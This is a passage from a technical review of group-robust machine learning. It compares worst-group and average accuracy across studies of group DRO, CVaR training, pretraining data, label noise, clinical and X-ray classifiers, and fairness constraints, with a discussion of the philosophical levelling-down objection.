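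The correlation also depended on the measure of robustness. Gardner and colleagues chose models by their CVaR risk, the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. For group DRO and a related method, this gave significantly lower worst-group accuracy than choosing by overall accuracy. This can happen because CVaR risk can favor a model that only guesses. A model that gives every example a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69 on each one, so its CVaR risk is also 0.69. A model that is right 95% of the time, but 99% confident when it is wrong, has a loss of 4.6 on its worst 5% of examples, so choosing by CVaR risk at that level would favor the first model.

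### Larger models and more pretraining

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested whether larger networks help the worst group under standard training. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, and trained each model until it fit nearly all its training data. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with the size of pretrained models. Replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 cut the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. On two CelebA tasks, size made no clear difference. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse as they grew larger.

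Larger networks usually have higher average accuracy, so both accuracies probably rise with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On CelebA, the worst group gains little from a larger network. Pham and colleagues note earlier findings that larger networks can have lower worst-group accuracy when training gives small groups extra weight. Their own results apply to ERM, and they still recommend group DRO when group labels are available.

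The data used for pretraining seem to matter more than size. Yang and colleagues started from versions of the same vision transformer that had learned from different image collections, then trained them with ERM. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Pretraining data | Images | Waterbirds | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with labels | 1.2 million | 51.2 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
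| ImageNet-21K, with labels | 14 million | 69.9 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| SWAG, with hashtags | 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, with captions | 400 million | 40.4 | 42.2 | 33.3 |
| LAION-2B, with captions | 2.3 billion | 39.6 | 49.2 | 33.3 |

In the first three rows, worst-group accuracy rises with the size of the collection. (The scores for NICO++, a set of pictures of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, are noisy because its roughly 350 groups have only 50 test images each.) The last two rows don't follow this pattern. On Waterbirds, models pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images did worse than one pretrained on 1.2 million labeled images. The training method also differed, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the images. Text models showed no simple benefit from more data either. RoBERTa was pretrained on far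 more text than BERT but scored 61.0% on the worst group of CivilComments, compared with BERT's 65.6%.

More data from the same source would not remove a conflict that exists in the population itself, so the choice of source matters. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work that found the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, came from the makeup of its training data rather than the quantity.

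The SpuriVerse results described earlier include two recent vision-language models, Qwen and Llama. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen did better on ordinary questions but worse on those with misleading features. The second difference is small enough to be noise, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model that is better on ordinary questions is also better on the hard ones.

### Curves that turn downward

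In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) examined majority and minority groups separately. They trained 500 models with ERM on each of six image datasets, varying the architecture, training time and settings as a commercial automated machine learning tool would. The majority group typically made up 90% of the training data. Three of the datasets had a spurious feature correlated with the label, while the other three had a rare minority group but no such correlation.

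The models lay close to a single curve, which the researchers call a "moon shape". Where there was a spurious correlation, part of the curve sloped downward, so models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. Elsewhere on the curve, both accuracies rose together. Without a spurious correlation, models with higher overall accuracy also tended to do better on the minority.

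Majority and minority accuracy can rise together along a curve, so a bend alone is not evidence that they conflict. If minority accuracy is always one unit lower than majority accuracy on the probit scale, majority accuracies of 84%, 98% and 99.9% go with minority accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98%, and these points form a curve on ordinary axes. Liang and colleagues found that the curves without a spurious correlation became straight lines on the probit scale, while the others stayed curved. The probit transformation preserves the order of accuracies, so it cannot create or remove a downward slope.

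Average accuracy can hide such a slope. If a new model gains 2 points on the majority and loses 10 on the minority, its average accuracy on a population with 90% majority cases changes by

$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 10 = +0.8$$

With equal weights, the change is −4 points. A developer who compares models by average accuracy would choose the new model without noticing the loss.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the spurious correlation causes the curvature by varying its strength in a set of 10,000 training images. The task was to tell things that fly (birds and planes) from things on land (cars and horses), and the spurious feature was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. They fixed the total numbers of vehicles and animals and the number of images per class, so only the correlation between vehicles and one label changed. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger.

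The shape appeared at each stage of training, in networks trained from scratch, and in a dataset with three groups of equal size, so several other possible causes do not explain it. On the dataset used to test robust training, it also appeared among models trained with group DRO and two other robust methods.

The curve makes it harder to estimate accuracy without labels. One method predicts models' accuracy from how often pairs of them agree on unlabeled data. Liang and colleagues found that it works when there is no spurious correlation but overestimates accuracy when there is one. Models that rely on the same background tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree even when they are wrong.

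### Trade-offs that a narrow sample hides

Teney and colleagues argue that large studies found straight lines and almost no downward slopes because the studies sampled too few kinds of model. On Camelyon17, they took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten more seeds and from one to ten passes over the data. This gave 1,000 ERM models.

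Among models built on the same pretrained network, more training usually raised accuracy on familiar hospitals slightly and lowered it on the new one. The researchers then trained 24 classifiers at a time with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These models covered a much wider range of accuracies, which made it obvious that models with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. In some cases both accuracies rose at first before one began to fall.

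When Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the pattern disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy on familiar hospitals and very different accuracy on the new one. An earlier study had reported the same kind of band and concluded that there was no trade-off. Tuning models for ordinary accuracy can also hide the pattern. Teney and colleagues criticize a benchmark study that tuned every method this way, reached 98% to 99% with all of them, and then reported no correlation with accuracy on shifted data.

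They also found downward slopes, to different extents, on four of five other datasets. Camelyon17 has no predefined worst group, so its results concern accuracy at a new hospital, but their review of earlier work includes CelebA. In another team's results on that dataset, the two accuracies generally rose together, though in some stretches one fell as the other rose.

The opposite mistake is to include models that do badly on both accuracies. Suppose five models have average accuracies of 94, 94.5, 95, 95.5 and 96%, and worst-group accuracies of 85, 80, 75, 70 and 65%. The correlation between the two is −1, but adding one failed model with 70% average accuracy and 30% worst-group accuracy changes it to +0.91.

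Comparing repeated runs of one algorithm avoids this problem, since the runs differ little in overall quality. Seo and Han plotted several runs of each algorithm on CelebA. Within every algorithm, runs with higher average accuracy tended to have lower robust accuracy, their term for worst-group or group-balanced accuracy. Over three ERM runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for average accuracy and 6.1 points for worst-group accuracy, so models with almost the same average accuracy can differ greatly in their accuracy on blond men. Across the eight unscaled methods in their CelebA results, the correlation between average and worst-group accuracy is −0.51.

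### Memorized label errors

Mislabeled training data can also turn the correlation negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed this first with colored handwritten digits. Networks had to tell whether a digit was less than 5, and the color gave a misleading hint. The researchers changed some training labels at random and trained each network until it fit every label, including the wrong ones. They then measured accuracy on data like the training data and on data where color was a weaker hint. Across networks, the two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were wrong.

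They repeated the test with more than 400 networks on a version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Complete | Positive |
| Noisy | Complete | Negative |
| Noisy | Incomplete | Positive but weaker |

The incomplete fits came from early stopping, stronger regularization or narrower networks.

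Sanyal and colleagues explain the result with a linear classifier. Because the true signal points to the correct label, the classifier can fit a wrong one only by giving weight to irrelevant features. These weights do little harm on familiar data, but if the irrelevant features all shift after training, their effects can add up and change the prediction. The researchers prove a lower bound on the chance of such an error. The bound grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses and the size of their weights.

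In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. If 10% of labels are wrong, a network must memorize 100 errors in a training set of 1,000 examples, but 10,000 in a set of 100,000.

These experiments measured accuracy on shifted data, not on the worst group. Still, the standard networks in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments also fit almost all their training data, so label errors could have a similar effect there. Label errors are probably not the only cause of a negative correlation, since Liang and colleagues found downward slopes without adding label noise.

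### Group-balanced accuracy is a different average

Yang and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rises almost linearly with group-balanced accuracy. This is weak evidence about average accuracy, because with four groups, group-balanced accuracy gives the worst one a weight of 25%, whatever its share of the data.

In their CelebA results, accuracy for blond men, the worst group, rose by 26.4 points from ERM to group DRO. That gain alone adds 6.6 points to group-balanced accuracy, but group-balanced accuracy rose by only 5.7 points, from 86.9% to 92.6%, so the other three groups together must have lost accuracy. Under the natural mix, the same gain adds only about 0.2 points to average accuracy, which fell by 3.7 points.

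The same difference appears across many methods. Their tables for three datasets give these correlations with worst-group accuracy over 19 algorithms:

| Dataset | Group-balanced accuracy | Average accuracy | Average accuracy, without LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.00 | −0.51 |
| CivilComments | 0.90 | 0.34 | −0.09 |

LfF trains a second network with extra weight on examples that a first, deliberately biased network performs poorly on. Its average accuracy on CelebA was 81.1%, about 9 points below the next lowest method. Removing LfF changes the correlation between average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA from zero to clearly negative. On Waterbirds, the average appears to weight groups by their share of the test set, where half the birds are on the unusual background, so it behaves much like group-balanced accuracy.

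### Two opposite results on choosing a model

A developer without group labels may have to choose a model by its overall accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found that this also tends to select a model with high worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues found the opposite when they used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. Worst-group accuracy was lower than if they had stopped at the point of highest worst-group test accuracy, by an average of 15.0 points on six datasets they considered representative and 10.2 points on all twelve.

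The losses differ widely between datasets, so we can check some explanations. The table covers the ten datasets with labeled attributes. Class imbalance is the difference between the shares of the most and least common classes, in percentage points. Cramér's V measures how strongly the attribute is correlated with the label, from 0 to 1. The task in MIMICNotes is to predict deaths in hospital from clinical notes. MIMIC-CXR and CXRMultisite consist of chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors.

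| Dataset | Points lost, stopping by overall accuracy | Points lost, stopping by worst-class accuracy | Class imbalance | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 30.9 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.03 |
| MIMICNotes | 19.9 | 0.1 | 81 | 0.01 |
| CelebA | 18.6 | 5.0 | 70 | 0.31 |
| CivilComments | 13.7 | 3.2 | 65 | 0.19 |
| CXRMultisite | 8.2 | 6.9 | 97 | 0.32 |
| Waterbirds | 7.2 | 0.8 | 54 | 0.87 |
| NICO++ | 7.1 | 5.3 | 3 | 0.20 |
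| MIMIC-CXR | 5.1 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| MetaShift | 1.9 | 1.5 | 13 | 0.41 |

The strength of the spurious feature explains the bend in Liang and colleagues' controlled experiment, but not these losses. The two largest are on CheXpert and MIMICNotes, where the attribute is almost uncorrelated with the label. Across the ten datasets, the loss has a correlation of −0.48 with Cramér's V and 0.68 with class imbalance. Ten datasets are too few for precise estimates, and Waterbirds is a special case. Its validation set splits each type of bird evenly between backgrounds, so overall accuracy on that set already penalizes a model that relies on the background.

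Class imbalance can cause large losses because a model can score well overall while doing poorly on the rare class. In CheXpert about 90% of the images belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class is 90% accurate but gets every example in some groups wrong. The model may therefore rarely predict the rare class at the stopping point with the highest overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues instead stopped when accuracy on the worst class was highest, which requires no attribute labels. This reduced the loss on CheXpert from 30.9 points to 0.4, and the average loss over all twelve datasets from 10.2 points to 2.4.

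Gardner and colleagues defined groups by attribute alone, while Yang and colleagues defined them by attribute and label together. As the earlier example of blond men showed, a model can get every example of a rare class wrong and still do well on every attribute-only group. Part of the agreement Gardner and colleagues found may therefore come from using a measure that is less sensitive to errors on rare classes.

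How the groups are defined does not fully explain whether the two accuracies rise together. MultiNLI and MetaShift have label-attribute groups but little class imbalance, and choosing models by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 4 points on each. Defining groups by attribute alone does not guarantee that the accuracies rise together either. In Liang and colleagues' controlled experiment, the majority and minority groups appear to be simply vehicles and animals, yet the relation between their accuracies became more curved as the spurious correlation grew.

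**What differs between the models.** Gardner and colleagues compared configurations of very different quality. Yang and colleagues compared stages of a single training run, where later stages may differ mainly in how the errors are divided among groups. A simple model shows why this matters. Let Q be a model's overall quality, which raises both accuracies equally, and let T be its tendency to favor the common groups. Each unit of T raises average accuracy by a points and lowers worst-group accuracy by b points. If Q and T vary independently across models, then

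$$\text{Cov}(A_{\text{avg}}, A_{\text{worst}}) = \text{Var}(Q) - ab\,\text{Var}(T)$$

If a is 1, b is 10 and T has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is positive only when the standard deviation of quality is above about 3.2 points. Quality can easily vary that much in a search that includes many poor configurations, but it will not across repeated runs of one algorithm on CelebA, where average accuracy typically varies by less than a point.

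This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the other two. It fits the high correlation across Gardner and colleagues' configurations, the negative slopes within each algorithm on CelebA, and the effect of removing LfF. It also implies that average accuracy is most useful for rejecting poor models. Among the good models that remain, the one with the highest average accuracy may have the lowest worst-group accuracy.

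## When robust training makes predictions worse for every group

Robust training can lower average accuracy while improving predictions for at least one group and worsening them for others, in which case a developer has to weigh the gain against the loss. It can also lower average accuracy without improving predictions for any group, so there is no gain to weigh. Average and worst-group accuracy aren't always enough to distinguish these cases. On MultiNLI, upweighting lowered both measures by 1.6 points, but predictions for the rarest group may still have improved, because the worst group can differ from one model to the next.

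If a developer knew every group's loss exactly, minimax training over the real groups could not raise the loss for all of them, because no other model can have a lower loss than a minimax model for every group at once. When predictions do get worse for every group, the training may be guarding against distributions that match no real group, or the training losses may be a poor guide to results on new cases. The developer may also be judging the model by a measure other than the loss.

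### A transfer to a noisy group

Take again two equally large groups of patients with disease rates of 90% and 50%, as in the earlier X-ray example. The model can't tell them apart, so every patient gets the same predicted probability p. For a group with true rate r, the expected log loss (cross-entropy for a yes-or-no outcome) is

$$L_r(p) = -r\ln p - (1-r)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest when p equals r, but even then it is 0.33 for the first group and 0.69 for the second, whose outcomes are as unpredictable as coin flips.

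| Training objective | Prediction | Loss, 90% group | Loss, 50% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Minimax | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Minimax training predicts 0.5 because any other value raises the noisy group's loss above 0.69. This lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.09 and raises the other group's by 0.25, so one group benefits, but by less than the other is harmed.

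Changing the prediction from 0.7 to 0.5 doesn't improve accuracy for either group. At 0.7, the classifier labels every patient as having the disease, which is right for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. A prediction of 0.5 is exactly at the usual threshold. If the classifier breaks the tie by tossing a coin, accuracy falls to 50% in the first group and stays at 50% in the second, as it would under any rule.

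### Ambiguity sets wider than the real groups

Both groups in that example were real. Methods that work without group labels have to protect against poor performance on groups that nobody has specified, so their ambiguity sets contain many distributions that no real population will ever match.

CVaR training minimizes the average loss over the worst-off fraction α of examples. (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance.) An equivalent definition uses an ambiguity set:

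$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta)] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad Q(z) \le \frac{P(z)}{\alpha} \;\text{ for every example } z$$

Here P is the training distribution. With α = 0.2, the worst-case distribution Q can give an example up to five times its normal weight. The set therefore includes any group that makes up at least 20% of the population, even if no one has identified it. It also includes any other collection of examples that large, such as one made up mostly of the model's mistakes.

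Other methods use a ball around the training distribution P, which is the set of every distribution Q whose divergence D(Q, P) is at most some radius ε. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two common kinds. A ball based on an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, allows the weights of existing examples to change. A ball based on the Wasserstein distance also allows the examples to move, with a penalty that grows with the distance. The paper's own method puts a Wasserstein ball around each group and protects against every mixture of distributions from these balls. For each training example, it searches for a nearby altered example with a higher loss and trains on that. This can help if conditions change within a group, for example at one hospital over time. But the ambiguity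 set is wider than that of group DRO, so it could include more implausible distributions.

Suppose the two real groups have rates of 90% and 70%, and the ambiguity set also includes a noisy imaginary group with a rate of 50%. Minimax training again predicts 0.5, which gives both real groups a loss of 0.69. Predicting 0.8, the average of the two real rates, would have given them losses of 0.36 and 0.64. The lower prediction is therefore worse for both real groups and helps only the imaginary one.

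CVaR training can create such a group by itself. In the pooled population, 80% of patients have the disease. For predictions above 0.5, the healthy 20% have the highest losses, so the worst-off fraction α consists of all of them plus some sick patients. If α is 40%, half of that fraction is healthy and half is sick, and the best prediction for it is 0.5. In general, the worst-off fraction has a disease rate of 1 − 0.2/α, and the trained model predicts that rate or 0.5, whichever is higher.

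| Fraction protected (α) | Prediction | Loss, 90% group | Loss, 70% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (standard training) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 67% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 40% or less | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Lowering α to 67% helps the 70% group at the other group's expense, and by that point the 70% group has gained all it can from a lower prediction. Lowering α further hurts both groups, and at α = 40% both are worse off than under standard training.

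Each real group makes up half of the population, so a developer might reasonably set α to 50%. That is already too cautious, because the worst half of the examples includes every healthy patient from both groups, which makes it noisier than either group. A Kullback–Leibler ball has the same problem, since it includes the coin-flip distribution once its radius reaches 0.22.

Any prediction above 0.5 still labels every patient as having the disease, so accuracy doesn't change until the last row. Excess caution makes the predicted probabilities worse before it lowers accuracy, which is also why a model can have a good robust risk score but low accuracy, as in Gardner and colleagues' experiments. Hospitals often act on the probabilities themselves, for example when they offer extra care to patients above a certain risk.

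### Predictions from hospital records

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether robust training improved performance on five clinical prediction tasks.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes to predict |
|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 212,140 | Death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, readmission within 30 days |
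| MIMIC-III (intensive care, one Boston hospital) | 21,139 | Death in hospital |
| eICU (intensive care across the United States) | 30,680 | Death in hospital |

The researchers defined attribute-only groups by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared standard training on all patients with these alternatives: training a separate model for each group, sampling equally from every group, choosing the stopping point and settings by worst-group results, and using five versions of group DRO. They measured AUROC, log loss and calibration error (the typical gap between predicted and observed risk).

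The alternatives rarely beat standard training for any group. In the two intensive-care databases, standard training was best overall, for the worst group and for each individual group. The alternatives made a few small gains in predicting deaths at Stanford. Equal sampling reduced calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.003. Choosing models by worst-group AUROC raised the AUROC for women by 0.007 but did not raise the worst group's AUROC. Group DRO improved only the calibration error for patients aged 75 to 90, which fell by about 0.004.

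When the groups were age bands, group DRO increased loss and calibration error and reduced AUROC, especially for younger patients. This may be because death rates differed by age. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that assigned every patient their group's death rate would have a log loss of 0.170 for the older group and 0.037 for the younger one. Group DRO compares raw losses, so it shifts weight to the oldest patients even if the model already predicts their outcomes as well as possible.

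The choice of measure also affects which group counts as the worst. Patients aged 18 to 30 had an AUROC of 0.73, as low as the oldest group's, but their death rate of 0.7% kept their log loss low. A method that targets the group with the highest loss would therefore not select them.

There may have been little accuracy to transfer between groups, because the Stanford models received each patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity as inputs. Martinez and colleagues proved that, with such inputs, one model can in principle be ideal for every group. A flexible network trained on that many patients may already come close to this ideal, in which case reweighting mostly adds noise.

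The study rules out large, consistent gains from these methods, but it could easily have missed modest ones, for two reasons. First, the researchers tuned the learning rate, network size and dropout (a form of regularization) for standard training and then reused those values for group DRO. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO needed much stronger regularization than standard training to do well, so it may have been at a disadvantage here. Second, the test groups contained few deaths. About 170 of the 24,638 Stanford patients aged 18 to 30 died, so a test set with a quarter of the patients would contain roughly 40 deaths. The confidence interval for that group's AUROC ran from 0.64 to 0.80.

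### Chest X-rays

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained networks to recognize a collapsed lung, a fracture, or the absence of any disease ("No Finding"). The groups were again defined only by an attribute (age, sex, or race and ethnicity).

Three of the methods are designed to improve performance on the worst-off cases. Group DRO uses group labels, while JTT and ARL do not. ARL trains a second network that assigns high weights to examples where the classifier does badly. The researchers chose settings by worst-group AUROC, which should favor these three methods.

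None of the methods significantly beat balanced ERM (the upweighting in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments). JTT and ARL tended to produce worse models with poorer calibration. Neither method uses group labels in training, so each can put weight on any high-loss example, including those that no model could get right. These results fit the explanation that the ambiguity sets are too wide, although the experiment didn't test it directly.

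Balanced ERM is itself a simple robust method, and in some cases it had a higher AUROC than standard training. The X-ray study is therefore evidence against the more complex robust methods, but not against giving small groups more weight.

Some of the noise came from the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist on the team checked 1,200 reports that the software had marked "No Finding", and only 64.1% of them described a normal X-ray. The labels were least reliable for patients over 80 and most reliable for those aged 18 to 40, and the models also did worse on older patients. A method that gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss could therefore concentrate on the group with the most wrong labels. The measured accuracy is also unreliable, because the test labels came from the same software.

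### Equality constraints

Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that aim for equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. This requirement does not favor high accuracy. If two groups have true positive rates of 90% and 80%, a model can equalize them by lowering both to 75%. That change would be worse under a worst-group objective, because the lowest rate falls from 80% to 75%.

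Three of the methods add a term to the loss that penalizes unequal predictions, and the researchers increased its weight step by step. At a large enough weight, the gaps between groups disappeared. But no group improved at any weight, except in true positive rate, and those gains came with equally clear losses in specificity, the share of negative cases that the model labels correctly. At the largest weights, AUROC fell sharply, and log loss and calibration error rose.

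Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same pattern in CelebA. They applied a range of published fairness methods to 13 labels, with men and women as the groups. These methods lowered accuracy for both groups, but more for the group that had been doing better, so the gap between them shrank.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a large network fits nearly all its training data. They split each group's test error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), systematic error that remains even with a typical training sample (B), and error that varies with the particular sample (V). The gap between groups a and b is then

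$$\left| (N_a + B_a + V_a) - (N_b + B_b + V_b) \right| \approx |V_a - V_b|$$

because the first two parts are close to zero when each image has one fixed label and the network can fit them all. On the training data, both groups have almost no errors, so an equality constraint is already satisfied and gives the network nothing useful to correct. Yet the methods still reduced the gap on test data. A random classifier has equal error rates in every group, so anything that makes a classifier more random, such as noise in the training updates, can narrow the gap.

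If the gap comes mainly from poor generalization, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend each photograph with similar ones that had the same label, and added the blends to the training data. In one version, they added blends only for the group that currently had the lowest accuracy. The figures in the table are averages over 32 labels, and the last column is the difference in true positive rate between men and women.

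| Training data and groups | Method | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 photographs, two groups | Standard | 89.41 | 85.68 | 23.18 |
| | Blends for all groups | 89.58 | 85.91 | 24.65 |
| 160,000 photographs, four groups | Standard | 87.37 | 61.74 | 21.99 |
| | Blends for all groups | 87.27 | 61.84 | 21.91 |
| | Blends for the worst group | 85.77 | 68.06 | 12.27 |

When the two groups were men and women, average and worst-group accuracy both rose slightly, but the gap in true positive rates grew, so anyone who chose the model with the smaller gap would have picked the less accurate one.

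The four groups in the lower half are defined partly by label, and for them the trade-off returns. Aiming the blends at the worst group raised its accuracy by 6.3 points but lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. This is consistent with the earlier theory about label-attribute groups.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making people more equal by making the better-off worse off. Zietlow and colleagues point out that their finding is more extreme, since the worse-off group also got worse predictions.

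The objection is that anyone who values equality for its own sake seems committed to the view that a change can be an improvement in one respect even if it benefits nobody. That view is hard to accept with medical classifiers, because missing more tumors in other groups does not help a patient whose own tumor goes undetected. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the objection in a 1991 lecture, although Temkin notes that opponents of egalitarianism had long held the position.

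One egalitarian reply is that equality is only one value among several. Hausman (2014) explains that the principle of equality does not imply that levelling down is ever good all things considered, only that it is always good in one regard. A simple scoring rule shows how this works. Add up the accuracies of two groups and subtract w times the gap between them:

| Group accuracies | Score |
|---|---|
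| 90 and 80 | 170 − 10w |
| 80 and 80 | 160 |
| 75 and 75 | 150 |

Someone with w = 0.5 sees some value in closing the gap but still prefers the first model, which scores 165. Lowering the better-off group to 80 raises the score only if w exceeds 1, and lowering both groups to 75 raises it only if w exceeds 2.

The drawback of this reply is that a person who never wants to approve of levelling down must keep w, the weight on equality, low. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection still minimizes the weight equality can have. The limit on w gets stricter as the population grows. If inequality is the sum of the gaps between all pairs, making the best-off person in a population of 1,001 worse off narrows 1,000 gaps at once, so w can't exceed 0.001.

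A more direct reply rejects the objection's premise. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection rests on a "person-affecting" view, roughly that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. An egalitarian can instead hold that an unfair distribution is bad even when correcting it helps no one. Other egalitarians care less about the gap itself than about whether it arose through injustice. If a classifier does badly on a group because hospitals gave its members fewer scans, that is a strong reason to collect the missing scans but a much weaker one to make the classifier less accurate for other patients.

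The objection is strongest for uses such as diagnosis, where one patient's accurate result takes nothing away from another patient. It is weaker when predictions decide who gets something scarce. If a hospital ranks patients for a limited number of places, less accurate scores for one group can move patients from another group up the list, so a model that is less accurate for every group may still benefit some people.

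The objection mostly does not apply to worst-group objectives, because they do not reward a smaller gap. It also does not apply to a minimum accuracy for each group, since lowering accuracy in other groups does not help meet the minimum. But the minimum should not cover true positive rates alone, because, as Zietlow and colleagues note, a classifier can reach a perfect true positive rate in every group by always predicting "yes".

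### Removing implausible distributions and unavoidable losses

A developer who wants to keep a worst-group objective can make it less pessimistic by narrowing the ambiguity set. In the example with rates of 90% and 70%, minimax training over only the real groups predicts 0.7, which gives losses of 0.44 and 0.61. When the set also contains the coin-flip group, both losses are 0.69. Narrowing the set requires knowing which groups are real, and a set that is too narrow leaves out groups that may matter later.

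The other approach keeps the set but changes how training compares the groups. Each group's loss is measured against the lowest loss that any model could achieve for it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \left( L_g(\theta) - L_g^{*} \right)$$

A group's excess loss is its loss minus the part that no prediction could avoid, and minimizing the largest excess loss is a form of minimax regret. In the first example, with rates of 90% and 50%, the unavoidable losses are 0.33 and 0.69. Minimizing the largest excess loss moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.715, where both groups have an excess loss of 0.10. The noisy group, with the 50% rate, no longer determines the prediction by itself, because most of its loss was unavoidable.

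Subtracting unavoidable losses also helps when the coin-flip group is imaginary. The prediction is again 0.715, which gives the real groups losses of 0.43 and 0.61, almost as low as if the developer had removed the imaginary group. But this works only for noisy groups. If the imaginary group had a disease rate of 10%, its outcomes would be as predictable as those of the 90% group, and the prediction would return to 0.5.

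In practice, developers have to estimate the unavoidable loss. One of the group DRO versions that Pfohl and colleagues tested subtracts the loss of a model that predicts the group's overall rate for every member (the 0.170 and 0.037 calculated above). When the groups were age bands, this version did the least harm of the five but still did not beat standard training. Its smaller harm is consistent with the explanation based on death rates.

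The group's overall rate can be a misleading baseline because it ignores the other inputs. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease and a blood test identifies them perfectly. The unavoidable loss is zero, but this method would subtract 0.69. Training could then give the group too little weight even though its predictions could still improve a lot.

### Estimating what each group can achieve

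Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate the unavoidable loss from the data. They define groups by the tests that patients received, so some groups provide much more information than others. Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Divide a group's training patients into several parts and set one aside.
2. Use the remaining patients to choose and train a model for that group alone, with a second round of cross-validation to compare candidate designs.
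3. Measure the model's loss on the part set aside, repeat for every part, and average the results.
4. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for smaller groups.

The margin prevents an overestimate from hiding a group's real shortfall. Training then works much like group DRO, except that a group gains weight according to its excess loss. The model also has a separate input network for each group, and an extra penalty promotes shared learning across groups.

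The researchers ran tests on three datasets. NHANES is a US health survey with 17,005 adults, used to predict cardiovascular disease. Fed-Heart has 920 heart patients from four hospitals, and EMBED has 128,680 breast-exam records that a model must sort into four levels of breast density. In a second version of each dataset, they gave every group a separate set of features. Each arrow goes from the result for REMIND, a method that applies group DRO to raw losses, to the result for the new method.

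| Dataset | Worst-group loss | Worst-group excess loss | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES, original features | 0.561 → 0.548 | 0.282 → 0.280 | 65.2 → 65.7 |
| NHANES, separate features | 0.622 → 0.590 | 0.299 → 0.278 | 62.8 → 64.5 |
| Fed-Heart, original features | 0.570 → 0.561 | 0.238 → 0.206 | 75.5 → 74.4 |
| Fed-Heart, separate features | 0.627 → 0.635 | 0.185 → 0.219 | 63.6 → 63.4 |
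| EMBED, original features | 3.042 → 1.052 | 2.339 → 0.240 | 64.2 → 62.2 |
| EMBED, separate features | 4.297 → 1.051 | 3.465 → 0.219 | 58.5 → 58.0 |

The largest reductions in loss are on EMBED, where worst-group accuracy fell slightly. Giving each of the four density levels a probability of 25% would produce a loss of 1.39, less than half of REMIND's loss. REMIND was therefore often very confident when it was wrong, and the new method mainly reduced this overconfidence rather than the number of errors.

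The clearest gain in accuracy, 1.7 points, came on NHANES with separate features, a version the researchers designed to make the groups' achievable losses differ more. With the original features, where those losses were closer, ordinary group DRO did better than either method in the table using only the features that all groups shared. Group DRO had a worst-group loss of 0.523 and a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%.

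On Fed-Heart with separate features, the new method had a higher excess loss than REMIND. Konti and colleagues suspect that unreliable estimates for the smallest hospitals are the cause. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the uncertainty margin lowered the estimated unavoidable loss from 0.237 to 0.027. Almost all of that hospital's loss then counted as avoidable, which brings back the problem of giving too much weight to a group that is hard to predict. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of subtracting unavoidable losses, because the two methods use different network designs.

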